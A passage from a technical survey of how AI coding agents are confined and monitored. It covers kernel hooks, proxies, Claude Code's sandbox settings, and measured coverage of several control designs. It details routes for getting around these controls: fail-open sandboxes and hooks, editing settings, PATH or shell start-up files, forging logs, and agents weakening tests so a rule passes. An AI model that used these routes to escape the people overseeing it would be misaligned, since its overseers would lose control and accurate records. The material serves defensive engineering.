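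| What happens after approval? | The token works for anything it permits until it expires or someone revokes it | The approval covers one request, and the proxy checks the next one afresh |
| What breaks? | Little, because Git supports helpers directly | Clients that reject the proxy's certificate, some signed requests, unsupported protocols and scripts that need the real token |

For an agent that reads text from strangers, the proxy is clearly a stronger design than a credential helper, and for Git alone the extra work is modest. The two can also work together. A helper can supply the local credential that Git needs inside the sandbox, since a stolen copy is useless without access to the proxy. Both depend on isolation, however. If the agent runs under the developer's own account with no sandbox, it can probably read the real token wherever the proxy stores it.

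## Enforcement in the operating-system kernel

A program can avoid a shim, a credential helper or a proxy setting, but it still needs system calls to open files, start other programs and make network connections. The kernel handles those calls the same way whether they come from the harness, a shell or an install script several levels down the process tree.

A kernel check on the agent's process tree therefore covers the file edit in action 2, everything the package manager and the tests do locally in actions 3 and 4, and the connections in actions 5 and 6. It doesn't cover work on other computers.

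### Seccomp, security modules and eBPF

Seccomp, one of several Linux mechanisms for such checks, applies a filter at the start of every system call, and child processes inherit the filter. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments. A file name is passed as a memory address, which the filter can't follow, so seccomp can forbid a kind of call but can't single out one file.

Linux security modules act later, through hooks that the kernel calls just before a sensitive operation. A module attached to a hook can refuse the operation. By then, the kernel has worked out which file or address the call refers to. SELinux and AppArmor apply an administrator's rules, while Landlock lets a process restrict itself and its children.

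Operators can attach eBPF programs to these hooks as well as to the network hooks that Khan tested. The kernel first verifies that a program will finish and will use memory safely. Programs can keep information between events in shared tables called maps. As *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes, the kernel also restricts who may load and attach programs, so an agent without that privilege can't remove the check.

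The type of hook determines whether a control can block an operation or only react to it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains that a program on a security-module hook runs before the operation completes and can refuse it. A program on a tracepoint, another kind of hook, runs after the event and can only observe it. A monitor can still kill the process, but the operation has already happened. Killing Git just after it starts will probably prevent a commit, which takes several more steps, but killing a process that has just deleted a file won't restore the file.

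### Races between the check and the operation

Researchers first tried to check system calls from outside the kernel. System-call interposition confines a program by having a monitor examine its system calls. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025) gives the example of Ghostscript, which the Netscape browser used to display documents. Ghostscript let a document read and write other files and start programs.

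*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) reported lessons from building a tool of this kind. It called the method powerful but warned that programs could easily circumvent a tool if its developer overlooked the pitfalls.

One such pitfall is a race. The program stores a file name in its own memory. The monitor reads the name and approves it, and then the kernel reads it again to carry out the call. If another part of the program changes the name between the two reads, the kernel opens a file that the monitor never approved. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) demonstrated attacks on concurrency flaws in GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. Such flaws could give a program extra privileges or keep its actions out of the audit log.

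A symbolic link redirects one path to another, so a monitor that checks only the text of a path may approve a link to a forbidden file. One early remedy was to open files without following links, but this broke programs that depended on links.

Security-module hooks largely solve both problems. As Galletta points out, a check on the same execution path as the operation uses the same arguments the kernel will use. It also avoids switching to a separate monitor process for every event. However, a hook checks only the operations that pass through it, and the whole kernel must be trusted, as with Son's gateway.

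### Rules that depend on earlier events

Seccomp and AppArmor check each event independently of earlier ones, so they are poorly suited to stopping attacks made of ordinary steps. In Galletta's example, an intruder reads an SSH key, connects to another machine on port 22, then runs a command. Many legitimate programs do each of these things, so a rule against any one of them would break normal work.

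Galletta's system, BPFence, records in a map that a process has read a key and then connected to port 22. If the process next tries to start a program, BPFence blocks the attempt and kills the process. Its compiler rejects any policy that specifies blocking for an event the kernel can only observe.

This example has a separate monitor for each process, and Galletta assumes that attackers don't spread the steps over several processes to evade a policy. Coding agents often spread steps this way with no intent to evade, because the harness starts a new process for each command. A rule for agents therefore has to track events across the whole process tree.

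### What developers ask of their agents

ActPlane, a kernel policy system that Zheng, Wu and colleagues published in June 2026, does carry history across processes. The researchers began by studying the rules that developers already write for agents in files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. They collected 84 of these files from 64 popular repositories and split them into 2,116 statements. Of these statements, 64% were policies, which required, forbade or set conditions on the agent's actions, and the rest described the project.

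| What a check would need | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning or wording | 17% | Explain the reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` |
| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to `main` |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

The last three rows make up the 83% of policies that Zheng and colleagues call observable at system level. Kernel hooks can enforce fewer than that, because ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents. It targets only the 607 policies in the last two rows, or 45% of the total. Still, 81% of the repositories had at least one policy that depended on several events.

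Most of the observable policies were also too vague to enforce as written. Only 26% named all the commands and paths involved. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and the rest depended on the current task. Language models labelled the statements, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100.

### Test before commit

ActPlane's answer to vague policies is to have an agent turn them into precise rules, which the kernel then enforces. A rule for a JavaScript project, modelled on one of the paper's examples, might look like this:

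```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule test-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Run npm test, then commit again."
```

ActPlane labels the agent's process, and child processes inherit the label. When any labelled process starts `git commit`, the kernel code checks whether `npm test` has finished successfully since the last change to a file under `src`. In the example task, the agent edits a file in action 2 and the tests pass in action 4, so the agent may commit. If it then edits the file again, it has to repeat the tests before committing. The rule also applies to a commit run by a script, which a harness hook would miss.

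Labels also follow data. A process that reads a file of secrets acquires that file's label, and so does any file it writes afterwards. Another rule can then block network connections from every process with the label.

A rule can have one of three effects. `block` refuses the operation before it happens, so the agent can try something else. `kill` ends the process after the operation, which suits a process that shouldn't be allowed to try again. `notify` lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a reminder. About two thirds of the clauses in the translated policies used `notify`. In each case, ActPlane records the reason given in the rule, and a harness hook can pass it to the model.

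An agent that writes its own rules could write useless ones, especially if hostile text has taken it over. The agent can therefore add to the rules loaded before it starts, but it cannot weaken them. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for the preloaded rules, and they describe the agent's own rules as a way to help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

The test-before-commit rule matches a command's name, as a shim does, so it wouldn't apply to a custom Git client that made the same commit. The client's file and network calls would still reach ActPlane's hooks, but a rule about those calls is harder to write because many harmless Git operations change the same files. A successful `npm test` also doesn't show that the tests are good, since the agent may have weakened them in action 2.

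### ActPlane's results

To test compliance, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules and had an agent generate five traces of coding work for each, two that followed the rule and three that broke it. In the violations, the forbidden action came from a direct tool call, a script, or a harmless-looking file. They replayed each trace, let an agent continue for up to five steps, and used a language model to judge the result. A violation counted as corrected only if the agent then complied.

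| Control | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The kernel's contribution is clearest in the detection rates. ActPlane detected 77% of violations, while the three controls on tool calls detected between 34% and 40% and missed nearly all violations hidden in harmless-looking files. Much of the rest of ActPlane's advantage comes from its explanations. Without them, it detected about as many violations, but the agent complied after only 31% of detections. However, ActPlane disrupted far more compliant traces with explanations than without.

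Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 disruptions, and rules that were too narrow missed violations. After the agent that wrote the rules received evidence of the 28 failures and revised the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of the same traces correctly. This shows that the rules can be repaired, but not how well the repaired rules would work on new cases.

The safety test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks that can't be completed without an unsafe side effect, such as leaking credentials. Without ActPlane, agents behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. With rules that a model wrote from each task's description, the number fell to 28, a reduction of 74%. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The remaining failures involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside services that the hooks didn't cover. The task descriptions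 contained the harmful requests, so the model could write rules against them in advance. A description wouldn't include an attack hidden in a file that the agent reads partway through the task.

On 21 longer coding tasks, ActPlane raised the score for following the user's request by 9.9 points but the score for complying with rules by only 2.8 points.

ActPlane adds little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to the time of a Linux kernel build. With 100 rules, the increase was at most 8.4%. No rule fired in these tests, so the figures exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

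### Facts that the kernel lacks

Toyoda and colleagues explain that to link a kernel record to the tool call behind it, a monitor must match it against a record from a check closer to the model. They also found that ActPlane's coverage depends on which hooks are in place. Neither the user's request nor the meaning of a payload reaches the kernel. In action 6, for example, TLS has already encrypted the pull request by the time the client sends it.

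Errico compares this position with three others in the AARM specification, again by analysing designs rather than measuring them:

| Position of the control | What the operator must control | Resistance to bypass | Context available | Enough on its own to meet the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway, such as an MCP proxy | Network | High | Limited | Yes |
| Code inside the agent's runtime | Agent's code | Medium | Full | Yes |
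| Kernel monitor | Host machine | Very high | None | No |
| Hook in a vendor's hosted agent | Policy only | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | If the hooks are sufficient |

The "No" follows from Errico's distinction between absolute prohibitions and decisions that depend on context. A kernel monitor can enforce the prohibitions, but on its own it can't make the contextual decisions or recognise when it has too little information to decide. The specification therefore forbids vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

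BPFence and ActPlane can both apply rules about an agent sending data out after reading sensitive files, provided someone has listed those files. Errico's claim that the kernel can't determine whether this is happening without application context therefore goes too far. Neither system can determine whether the user wanted the data sent, but ActPlane narrows this gap by having a model read the task beforehand and write rules for the kernel to enforce.

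### Tether: remembering where data went

Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) goes further in tracking data, and it checks what a command does before applying the effects. The monitor runs each command against a temporary layer over the file system, which collects the changes so that the real files stay untouched. The tracing program `strace` records the system calls, and a local proxy holds outgoing requests. Tether translates the record into simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file", and checks them against a policy. If every action passes, Tether applies the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

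In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. The label would also carry over if the data were copied through temporary files. A monitor that evaluated each command by its text could not distinguish the two uploads.

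Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When the model also received Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless sessions.

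The perfect score may overstate how well the policy works on unfamiliar sessions, because the team refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions. The score also excludes sessions with actions that Tether doesn't model, such as background processes and database queries. Tether can block these actions outright but can't evaluate them. In more than a fifth of the remaining sessions in each benchmark, a decision would have required reading the content, for example when an agent puts malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit.

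Tether also cannot see how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, it treats the second as containing data from the first. A broad text search that happens to open a secret file can therefore cause later actions to fail, which explains 17 of the 74 false alarms. Machine-checked proofs show, for example, that the policy never lets secret data leave the machine, but they hold only if Tether translates the system calls correctly. When the team used a model to attack the system, 40% of attempts succeeded against an early version and none against the third.

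The prototype runs `strace` outside the kernel, so it is presumably exposed to the kind of race Watson demonstrated. It is also slow, and Sistla and colleagues suggest eBPF as a faster replacement for `strace`. The prototype decrypts HTTPS only for the simulated services used in the tests.

### Kairos: postponing the decision

*Kairos* addresses cases in which even a complete history isn't enough, because the evidence comes later. Suppose an outside setup guide tells the agent to install a Git hook that runs before each commit. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing would often block legitimate work. But this hook may be malicious, and the file write wouldn't show it.

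Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and controls its file and network channels from the host. A policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and approved destinations. Kairos releases an effect immediately if the values that determine it, such as a recipient or an address, come from a trusted source and the policy allows its data to go to that destination. It refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids and holds the rest, while the agent continues as if they had happened. In the example, the agent later makes a commit, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send out a private key, and Kairos refuses the transfer under the policy. An oracle, which can be a language model or a person, then reviews what happened and discards the hook.

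Kairos can delay some effects until the oracle decides. It can hold file changes in a temporary layer, and when the reply to a request would only report success, it can give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a page, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out. The oracle can release only effects that the policy left undecided, so it can't override the policy's refusals.

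On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results compare well with those of Progent and CaMeL, which both control tool calls. Progent restricts calls with a policy that a model derives from the task, and CaMeL runs a program fixed at the start.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
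| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing every uncertain effect | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for postponing decisions, which doubled the number of completed tasks without a measurable loss of security. The policy released 83% of effects in ordinary tasks without consulting the oracle, which kept the extra use of model text to 17.7%. The boundary added about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request.

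Postponing effects works less well on open-ended tasks, where later steps often depend on an effect that Kairos is holding. In a benchmark of such tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their work with Kairos and 55.5% without a defence, although attacks succeeded far less often with Kairos. If Kairos rejects a held effect, it can restore the files but can't erase the event from the model's context, so it can only tell the agent that the effect never took place.

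The oracle also has to process the untrusted text, so an injection may mislead it. When an attacker rewrote injections to get past Kairos, 8.8% succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. Kairos traces data by matching text, so it can miss sensitive data that the agent has rewritten or encoded.

These benchmarks also didn't test the hardest part of working at a system boundary, which is judging an agent's actions from file operations and network requests alone. Their tools are simulated, so an adapter passed Kairos the name and arguments of every tool call, and the policy used them. Kairos wouldn't have that information in a real deployment, and the published results don't show how much accuracy it would lose.

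## What happens when an interceptor fails, is exempted or is altered

Kernel mechanisms are hard for an agent to alter, but ordinary software starts them, configures them and determines what happens when they fail. Anderson's requirement that a mechanism be tamper-proof therefore extends to that software and its files. A control can also stop working without any interference, because a package is missing or someone exempted a command. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents its behaviour in these cases in detail.

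### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if actions go ahead when it isn't working, and fails closed if they stop. Claude Code's shell sandbox fails open by default. Anthropic explains that Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. On Linux, this can happen just because `bubblewrap`, the program that isolates files, isn't installed. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead.

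A separate setting, strict sandbox mode, stops Claude from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox, but it does nothing about a sandbox that never started. In that case, an operator who turned on only strict mode may believe that every command is sandboxed when none is.

Hooks fail open too. A hook that runs a command blocks an action by exiting with status 2. According to Anthropic, any other non-zero status counts as a non-blocking error, and execution continues. A checker that crashes usually exits with some other status, so the action it was checking goes ahead. Since version 2.1.295, an `onFailure` setting can make a failed command hook block the action.

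A hook can also call a tool on an MCP server. If the server hasn't connected within the time limit, or the tool returns an error, the action again proceeds. Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for firm prohibitions, because the filter that decides whether a hook runs is best-effort.

For other controls, the result depends mostly on whether the action needs something that the control supplies, such as a network route or a token:

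| Control | What happens if it stops working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MCP proxy | The harness loses its connection to the servers behind the proxy | Closed for those servers' tools |
| Egress proxy with forced egress | Connections have nowhere to go | Closed |
| Egress proxy set only through variables | Programs that read the variables fail, and others connect directly | Partly open |
| PATH shim whose file is gone | The shell finds the real program in a later directory | Open |
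| Credential helper | Git tries the next helper, then prompts | Closed, unless another source has credentials |
| Credential-attaching proxy | The service never receives the real token | Closed |

Kernel controls can also fail to start. Toyoda and colleagues managed to load ActPlane's programs on only one of the three kernel versions they tried, so a routine kernel update could remove the check. Whether the agent starts anyway depends on the software that launches it.

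A control that fails closed is easy to notice because work stops. *Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026) describes a sandbox tool for Claude Code that, in May 2026, left the network open and had no pass-or-fail test for it, since any fault would make Claude fail on first use. The tool has confined Claude's network access by default since 18 June. If the confinement failed to apply, Claude would work normally and nobody would notice. A single environment variable also turns the confinement off.

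Failing closed can make a tool unavailable, though. In Claude Code, for example, administrators can deliver an organisation's policy as managed settings from a server. By default, if Claude Code can't fetch the settings, it uses the last copy it saved, and on a machine that has never fetched them, it starts without them. Even when the fetch works, a first session may open briefly before the settings arrive. Anthropic offers an option that makes Claude Code exit when the fetch fails, but then developers can't start it while the server is unreachable.

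When part of a policy is invalid, Claude Code decides what to do setting by setting. Anthropic documents these cases:

- If a managed settings file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code refuses to start.
- Most invalid on-off values for the sandbox count as the strictest choice.
- If the list of denied domains contains an invalid entry, Claude Code ignores the managed list of allowed domains too, so the policy grants nothing until someone fixes it.
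- An invalid `failIfUnavailable` has no effect, so that a typing error can't stop a whole company from working. The sandbox then goes back to failing open.
- If the operating system denies access to the policy file and no other administrator source supplies a policy, sessions start without one.

Failing closed is better for unattended agents because nobody is there to notice a missing boundary. It matters less when a developer approves each command. Claude Code skips prompts only for commands that run in the sandbox, so the prompts presumably return when the sandbox is missing, but a mode without prompts would have no check left.

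### Exemptions and who approves them

Commands can run outside Claude Code's sandbox if the operator has put them on the exclusion list, or if they fail inside it and Claude retries them outside. They then have the user's full access.

Claude starts a retry itself, by resubmitting the command with a parameter that turns the sandbox off. The approval is therefore the main safeguard, and in a terminal session it depends on the permission mode:

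| Permission mode | Who approves a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user |
| `acceptEdits`, which accepts file edits automatically | The user |
| Auto | A classifier model that reviews the command |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody, and Claude Code refuses the retry |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody, and the command runs |

In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt before an excluded command runs, unless the command is read-only or an allow rule covers it. In auto mode, the classifier reviews excluded commands, with the same exceptions. In `bypassPermissions` mode, they normally run without a prompt.

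An existing allow rule can also approve a retry. Suppose that in action 4 the developer approves `npm test` and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code saves this as an allow rule in the project's local settings. Anthropic notes that the rule normally applies across the whole repository. Weeks later, the developer turns on the sandbox. A test fails because it needs a database that the sandbox blocks, and Claude retries the command outside the sandbox. The rule matches, so the tests, including code the agent wrote, run without a prompt and with the developer's full access.

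Rules with wildcards carry more risk. Some forms of `make`, a common build tool, cause repeated prompts even in the sandbox, and Anthropic shows how to stop them with a rule that allows every `make` command. The same rule also approves unsandboxed retries of those commands, and the agent may be able to edit the file that defines what `make` runs. Anthropic warns of this effect beside the example.

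An operator can add an ask rule for the parameter that turns off the sandbox. The rule takes precedence over allow rules and triggers a prompt even in auto and `bypassPermissions` modes. In strict sandbox mode, Claude Code ignores the parameter, but commands on the exclusion list still run outside the sandbox.

An approval prompt helps only if the user can judge the action from it. The sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's own configuration, so merging a Git branch can fail when the branch changes a configuration file. Anthropic suggests approving the retry or running the merge in another terminal, but either would install the changed file. If a stranger wrote the branch, the sandbox may have blocked something dangerous. The prompt shows an ordinary merge command, so the user would need to inspect the branch before approving.

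### What the agent can alter

A control also depends on the files that contain its rules, name its proxy or determine which program runs. An agent that can write to any of these files can change the control without attacking it directly.

Claude Code takes most settings from the highest level that defines them:

1. Managed settings, which the organisation's administrators deploy.
2. Settings given on the command line for one session.
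3. The developer's local settings for the project.
4. The project's shared settings, which developers usually commit to the repository.
5. The developer's user settings for all projects.

The third and fourth levels are normally files inside the project, where the agent works. They rank above the developer's general settings, so a repository can override some of the developer's choices. Claude Code reloads most settings when a file changes, so an edit can take effect in the same session.

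To limit this, Claude Code ignores certain settings in project files, including the one that turns off file restrictions. The sandbox also blocks writes to the settings files, Claude Code's hook directories and MCP configuration, and the project's Git hooks, even if a rule allows writes to the surrounding directory.

Administrators can also make the sandbox "admin-required", in which case Claude Code ignores repository settings that loosen it. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the developer had turned them off in the user settings. Any settings file can still name the port of a replacement proxy unless an administrator or user has applied one of the relevant locks. Claude Code's domain rules then no longer apply to the traffic.

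In Claude Code, an administrator's setting overrides a developer's when it is a single value, but Claude Code merges most lists from different levels. A developer can therefore add domains to the organisation's allowlist unless the administrator has locked it. Administrators can't lock the list of commands excluded from the sandbox. If they require the sandbox, Claude Code ignores a repository's entries in that list but still accepts the developer's own.

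A developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit even managed settings, so organisations use device-management software to restore them on a schedule. Anthropic describes settings delivered from its server as a client-side control, "not a security boundary". Claude Code doesn't fetch these settings if a shell variable selects another model provider. An agent that could write to the developer's shell start-up file could set that variable for later sessions.

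No list of protected files can include everything that a later program will read. Docker Compose, which starts groups of containers, reads its instructions from a file that is often in the project. If an operator exempts `docker compose` from the sandbox, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and so choose what the command does outside it.

A writable directory in `PATH` creates the same problem, because the agent could replace a program that the developer or a hook runs later. It could also replace a shim. omamori's status command checks its shims, hooks, configuration and the order of `PATH`. It detects a hook whose instructions have changed even if the version comment is intact. omamori also blocks an agent's attempts to disable or uninstall it, unless the process has lost the environment marker that identifies it as an agent's.

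File and network restrictions also depend on each other. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole disk, including files that contain credentials, so the network restrictions are the main thing that stops a hostile install script from sending those credentials out. The network restrictions in turn depend on file restrictions, because a command that can write to start-up files or hooks can add code that later runs outside the sandbox. Locking the domain list doesn't remove that risk, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

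Anthropic therefore advises operators who loosen either kind of restriction to check that the change doesn't undo the other. For instance, letting an agent write to a directory in `PATH` can also give it network access.

### Logs and the actions missing from them

An operator can log changes to a control's files. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a `ConfigChange` event that runs a hook when a configuration file changes during a session. The hook can record an edit to a managed settings file but can't block it. The hook doesn't run when settings arrive from Anthropic's server or through device management, so administrators need other records for those changes.

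The agent may also try to alter the log itself. To make such changes detectable, omamori links its log entries into a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the one before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the next entry.

Anyone could recompute plain hashes after an edit, so omamori also signs the entries with a secret created at installation. An agent that obtained the secret could sign a false history. omamori's hooks block shell commands that try to read the secret, but they miss the same things as other checks on command text. Sending each entry to another machine as it is written is safer, because the agent can't change that copy. The copy also helps if someone deletes the newest entries, because a hash chain shortened this way is still valid.

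A log with a valid chain can still be incomplete. omamori records only the commands that reach it, so if a Python script deletes a directory without running `rm`, the log has no entry for the deletion. The chain still passes every test because nobody changed an entry. An MCP proxy's log has the same gap when the agent uses a built-in tool.

A record of a refusal can also be wrong, for example if a control logs a denial but fails to stop the action. Toyoda and colleagues treat every decision record as a claim and compare it with what the kernel observed.

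### Testing that a control is ready

A proxy can start before it has loaded its rules, so checking that a control's process is running isn't enough. Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues send one action that the policy must deny. They continue only if the control refuses the action and a record of the refusal appears.

An operator can do the same before giving an agent work. To test an egress proxy, for example, the operator could set up a web server that isn't on the allowlist and have the agent run a command that contacts it. The server must respond to requests from outside the sandbox, because otherwise the agent's request would fail even if the proxy blocked nothing.

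| Did the request reach the server? | Did the proxy record a refusal? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The proxy received the request and its refusal worked |
| No | No | Something else blocked the request, or the log isn't working |
| Yes | No | The request bypassed the proxy, or the proxy allowed it |
| Yes | Yes | The proxy recorded a refusal that didn't stop the request |

Only the first result is a pass. In the second, the agent may be safely confined, but the operator has no evidence that the proxy's rules work.

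The test has to take the same route as the agent's real actions. In Claude Code, a command the user types at the `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands. If Claude then asks to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the user should decline, because the retry would test the exemption instead of the sandbox. omamori has a command that verifies its policy rules, but correct rules don't help if `PATH` resolves the agent's command to a different program.

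Each test covers only one route, so an operator who relies on a shim, an egress proxy and a credential-attaching proxy needs to test each one with a forbidden action. The tests should run whenever the environment starts and after updates or changes to its settings.

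## Measured coverage, alone and in combination

Attempting a single forbidden action tests a control on only one route, so measuring how much of an agent's activity the control checks requires a list of all the routes and an independent record of what happened on them. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to provide both. It first predicts from a control's source code which routes the control can check, then runs a fixed set of actions on a real deployment and compares the control's log with what the kernel recorded.

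### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues started from the paths through which actions take effect in real harnesses. They and two language models drew up separate lists of these paths, then criticised each other's lists until they agreed on 15. This doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

They also identified eight designs. Each combines a place where a control can stand with any routes that the deployment closes:

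1. No control.
2. An MCP proxy, which they call a gateway, in front of tool servers reached over HTTP.
3. The same proxy with forced egress, so that other outgoing connections fail.
4. Forced egress with every tool server behind the proxy, including local ones.
5. The harness's own permission checks.
6. Those permission checks plus an MCP proxy for HTTP tool servers.
7. A policy engine inside the harness's process.
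8. A control in the kernel.

For each path and design, they worked out which outcome to expect: checked, bypassed, or prevented by something outside the policy. With no control, every path is bypassed. Designs 5 to 7 have identical outcomes, so they share a column here:

| Path | MCP proxy | MCP proxy, forced egress | All tool servers proxied, forced egress | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
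| Function tool that changes only the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or socket operation by the harness's own process | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Subprocess started for a tool call, such as a shell | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
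| Local service that acts or relays | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call over standard input and output | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call over another local channel | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
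| Delegation to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler or daemon | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Background process that outlives its tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Model text that the harness acts on without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Other protocol request, such as reading a resource | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
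| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

"Depends" marks outcomes that vary with how the operator has connected the parts. If a tool calls another tool server, the proxy checks the inner call only if the tool sends it through the proxy. The check covers a sub-agent's actions if the sub-agent shares the main agent's dispatcher or inherits its enforcement settings. When a harness acts on plain model text, forced egress applies only if the action opens a network connection. An MCP proxy can check resource requests if it evaluates them instead of just relaying them. A kernel control observes a scheduled job only if the job eventually triggers one of the control's hooks.

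Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing products into these designs, mostly from documentation. The largest group was MCP proxies and similar gateways, although the basic version of this design checks only one of the 15 paths. The designs inside the harness check five, and the one at the kernel checks 13.

Some vendors publish their products' gaps. HOL's *Non-coverage contract* lists what the company's Guard product misses in each harness. In Codex, for example, Guard receives nothing about file edits that the model applies without a tool call, which suggests that such edits occur in practice. In OpenCode, file reads and writes bypass Guard unless OpenCode's own permission rules block them. These are the vendor's statements rather than measurements, but an operator can use them to decide what to test.

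### How guardscope scores an action

The test workload has 15 actions, which are separate from the 15 paths. Seven are tool calls, sent over HTTP or through standard input and output. The other eight are file writes, process starts, credential access and two direct network connections. A script replays them through the harness without a model, so every run attempts the same actions.

A separate sensor called Tracee supplies the kernel record. Guardscope uses the comparison to score an action as checked and allowed, checked and denied, bypassed, prevented or indeterminate. It confirms a denial by checking that the action left no trace in the kernel record, so a refusal that didn't stop the action isn't counted as a denial.

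Toyoda and colleagues ran every design with Pi, an agent harness. The MCP proxy in most runs was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and they also tested a second proxy, agentgateway. ActPlane was the kernel control. They repeated the basic proxy test with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got the same counts as with Pi. Each design had a trial run first, to keep start-up effects out of the measured run.

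| Design | HTTP tool calls | Tool calls over standard input and output | Direct connections (2) | File writes, process starts and credential access (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP proxy | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| MCP proxy, forced egress | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| All tool servers proxied, forced egress | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Harness permissions | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
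| Harness permissions and MCP proxy | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Policy engine in the harness | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| ActPlane in the kernel | Bypassed | Bypassed | One checked, one bypassed | Checked |

Harness permissions and an MCP proxy together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation. An operator who read only the logs from these two controls would find a complete record of the tool calls but no sign of the other eight actions.

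### Why process starts went unchecked

The two tables seem inconsistent about processes. The first lists controls inside the harness as checking subprocesses, but in the runs every process start bypassed those controls.

The difference is what starts the process. When a model requests a shell command through a tool call, the harness can check the call before starting the shell. But code running in the harness's process can start a program directly, with no new tool call to check. The workload tested only these direct starts (the second path in the table), not subprocesses dispatched through tool calls.

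The runs therefore don't show whether harness permissions catch ordinary shell commands. This matters more for coding agents, because actions 3 to 6 of the example task all start as dispatched commands.

Even when a check applies, it covers only the command itself. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti policy and visibility for AI coding agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit for Prempti, a tool that checks coding agents' tool calls, and recommends using Falco, a related security tool, to monitor at the kernel level what the commands do when they run.

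### What a position allows and what its hooks cover

A kernel control could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths. In the measured run, ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed all seven tool calls and one message sent over UDP.

The UDP message shows how one missing hook can leave a gap. Zheng and colleagues list hooks for starting and ending processes, for common file operations and for `connect`, but none for sending a datagram, for which Khan needed separate hooks. Toyoda and colleagues attribute the miss to a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks, not to its position in the kernel. Developers could overlook the need for a separate rule on sending, so *landlock* (Buffet, 2025), a proposed addition to that Linux module's documentation, explicitly notes that blocking UDP completely requires rules for both connecting and sending.

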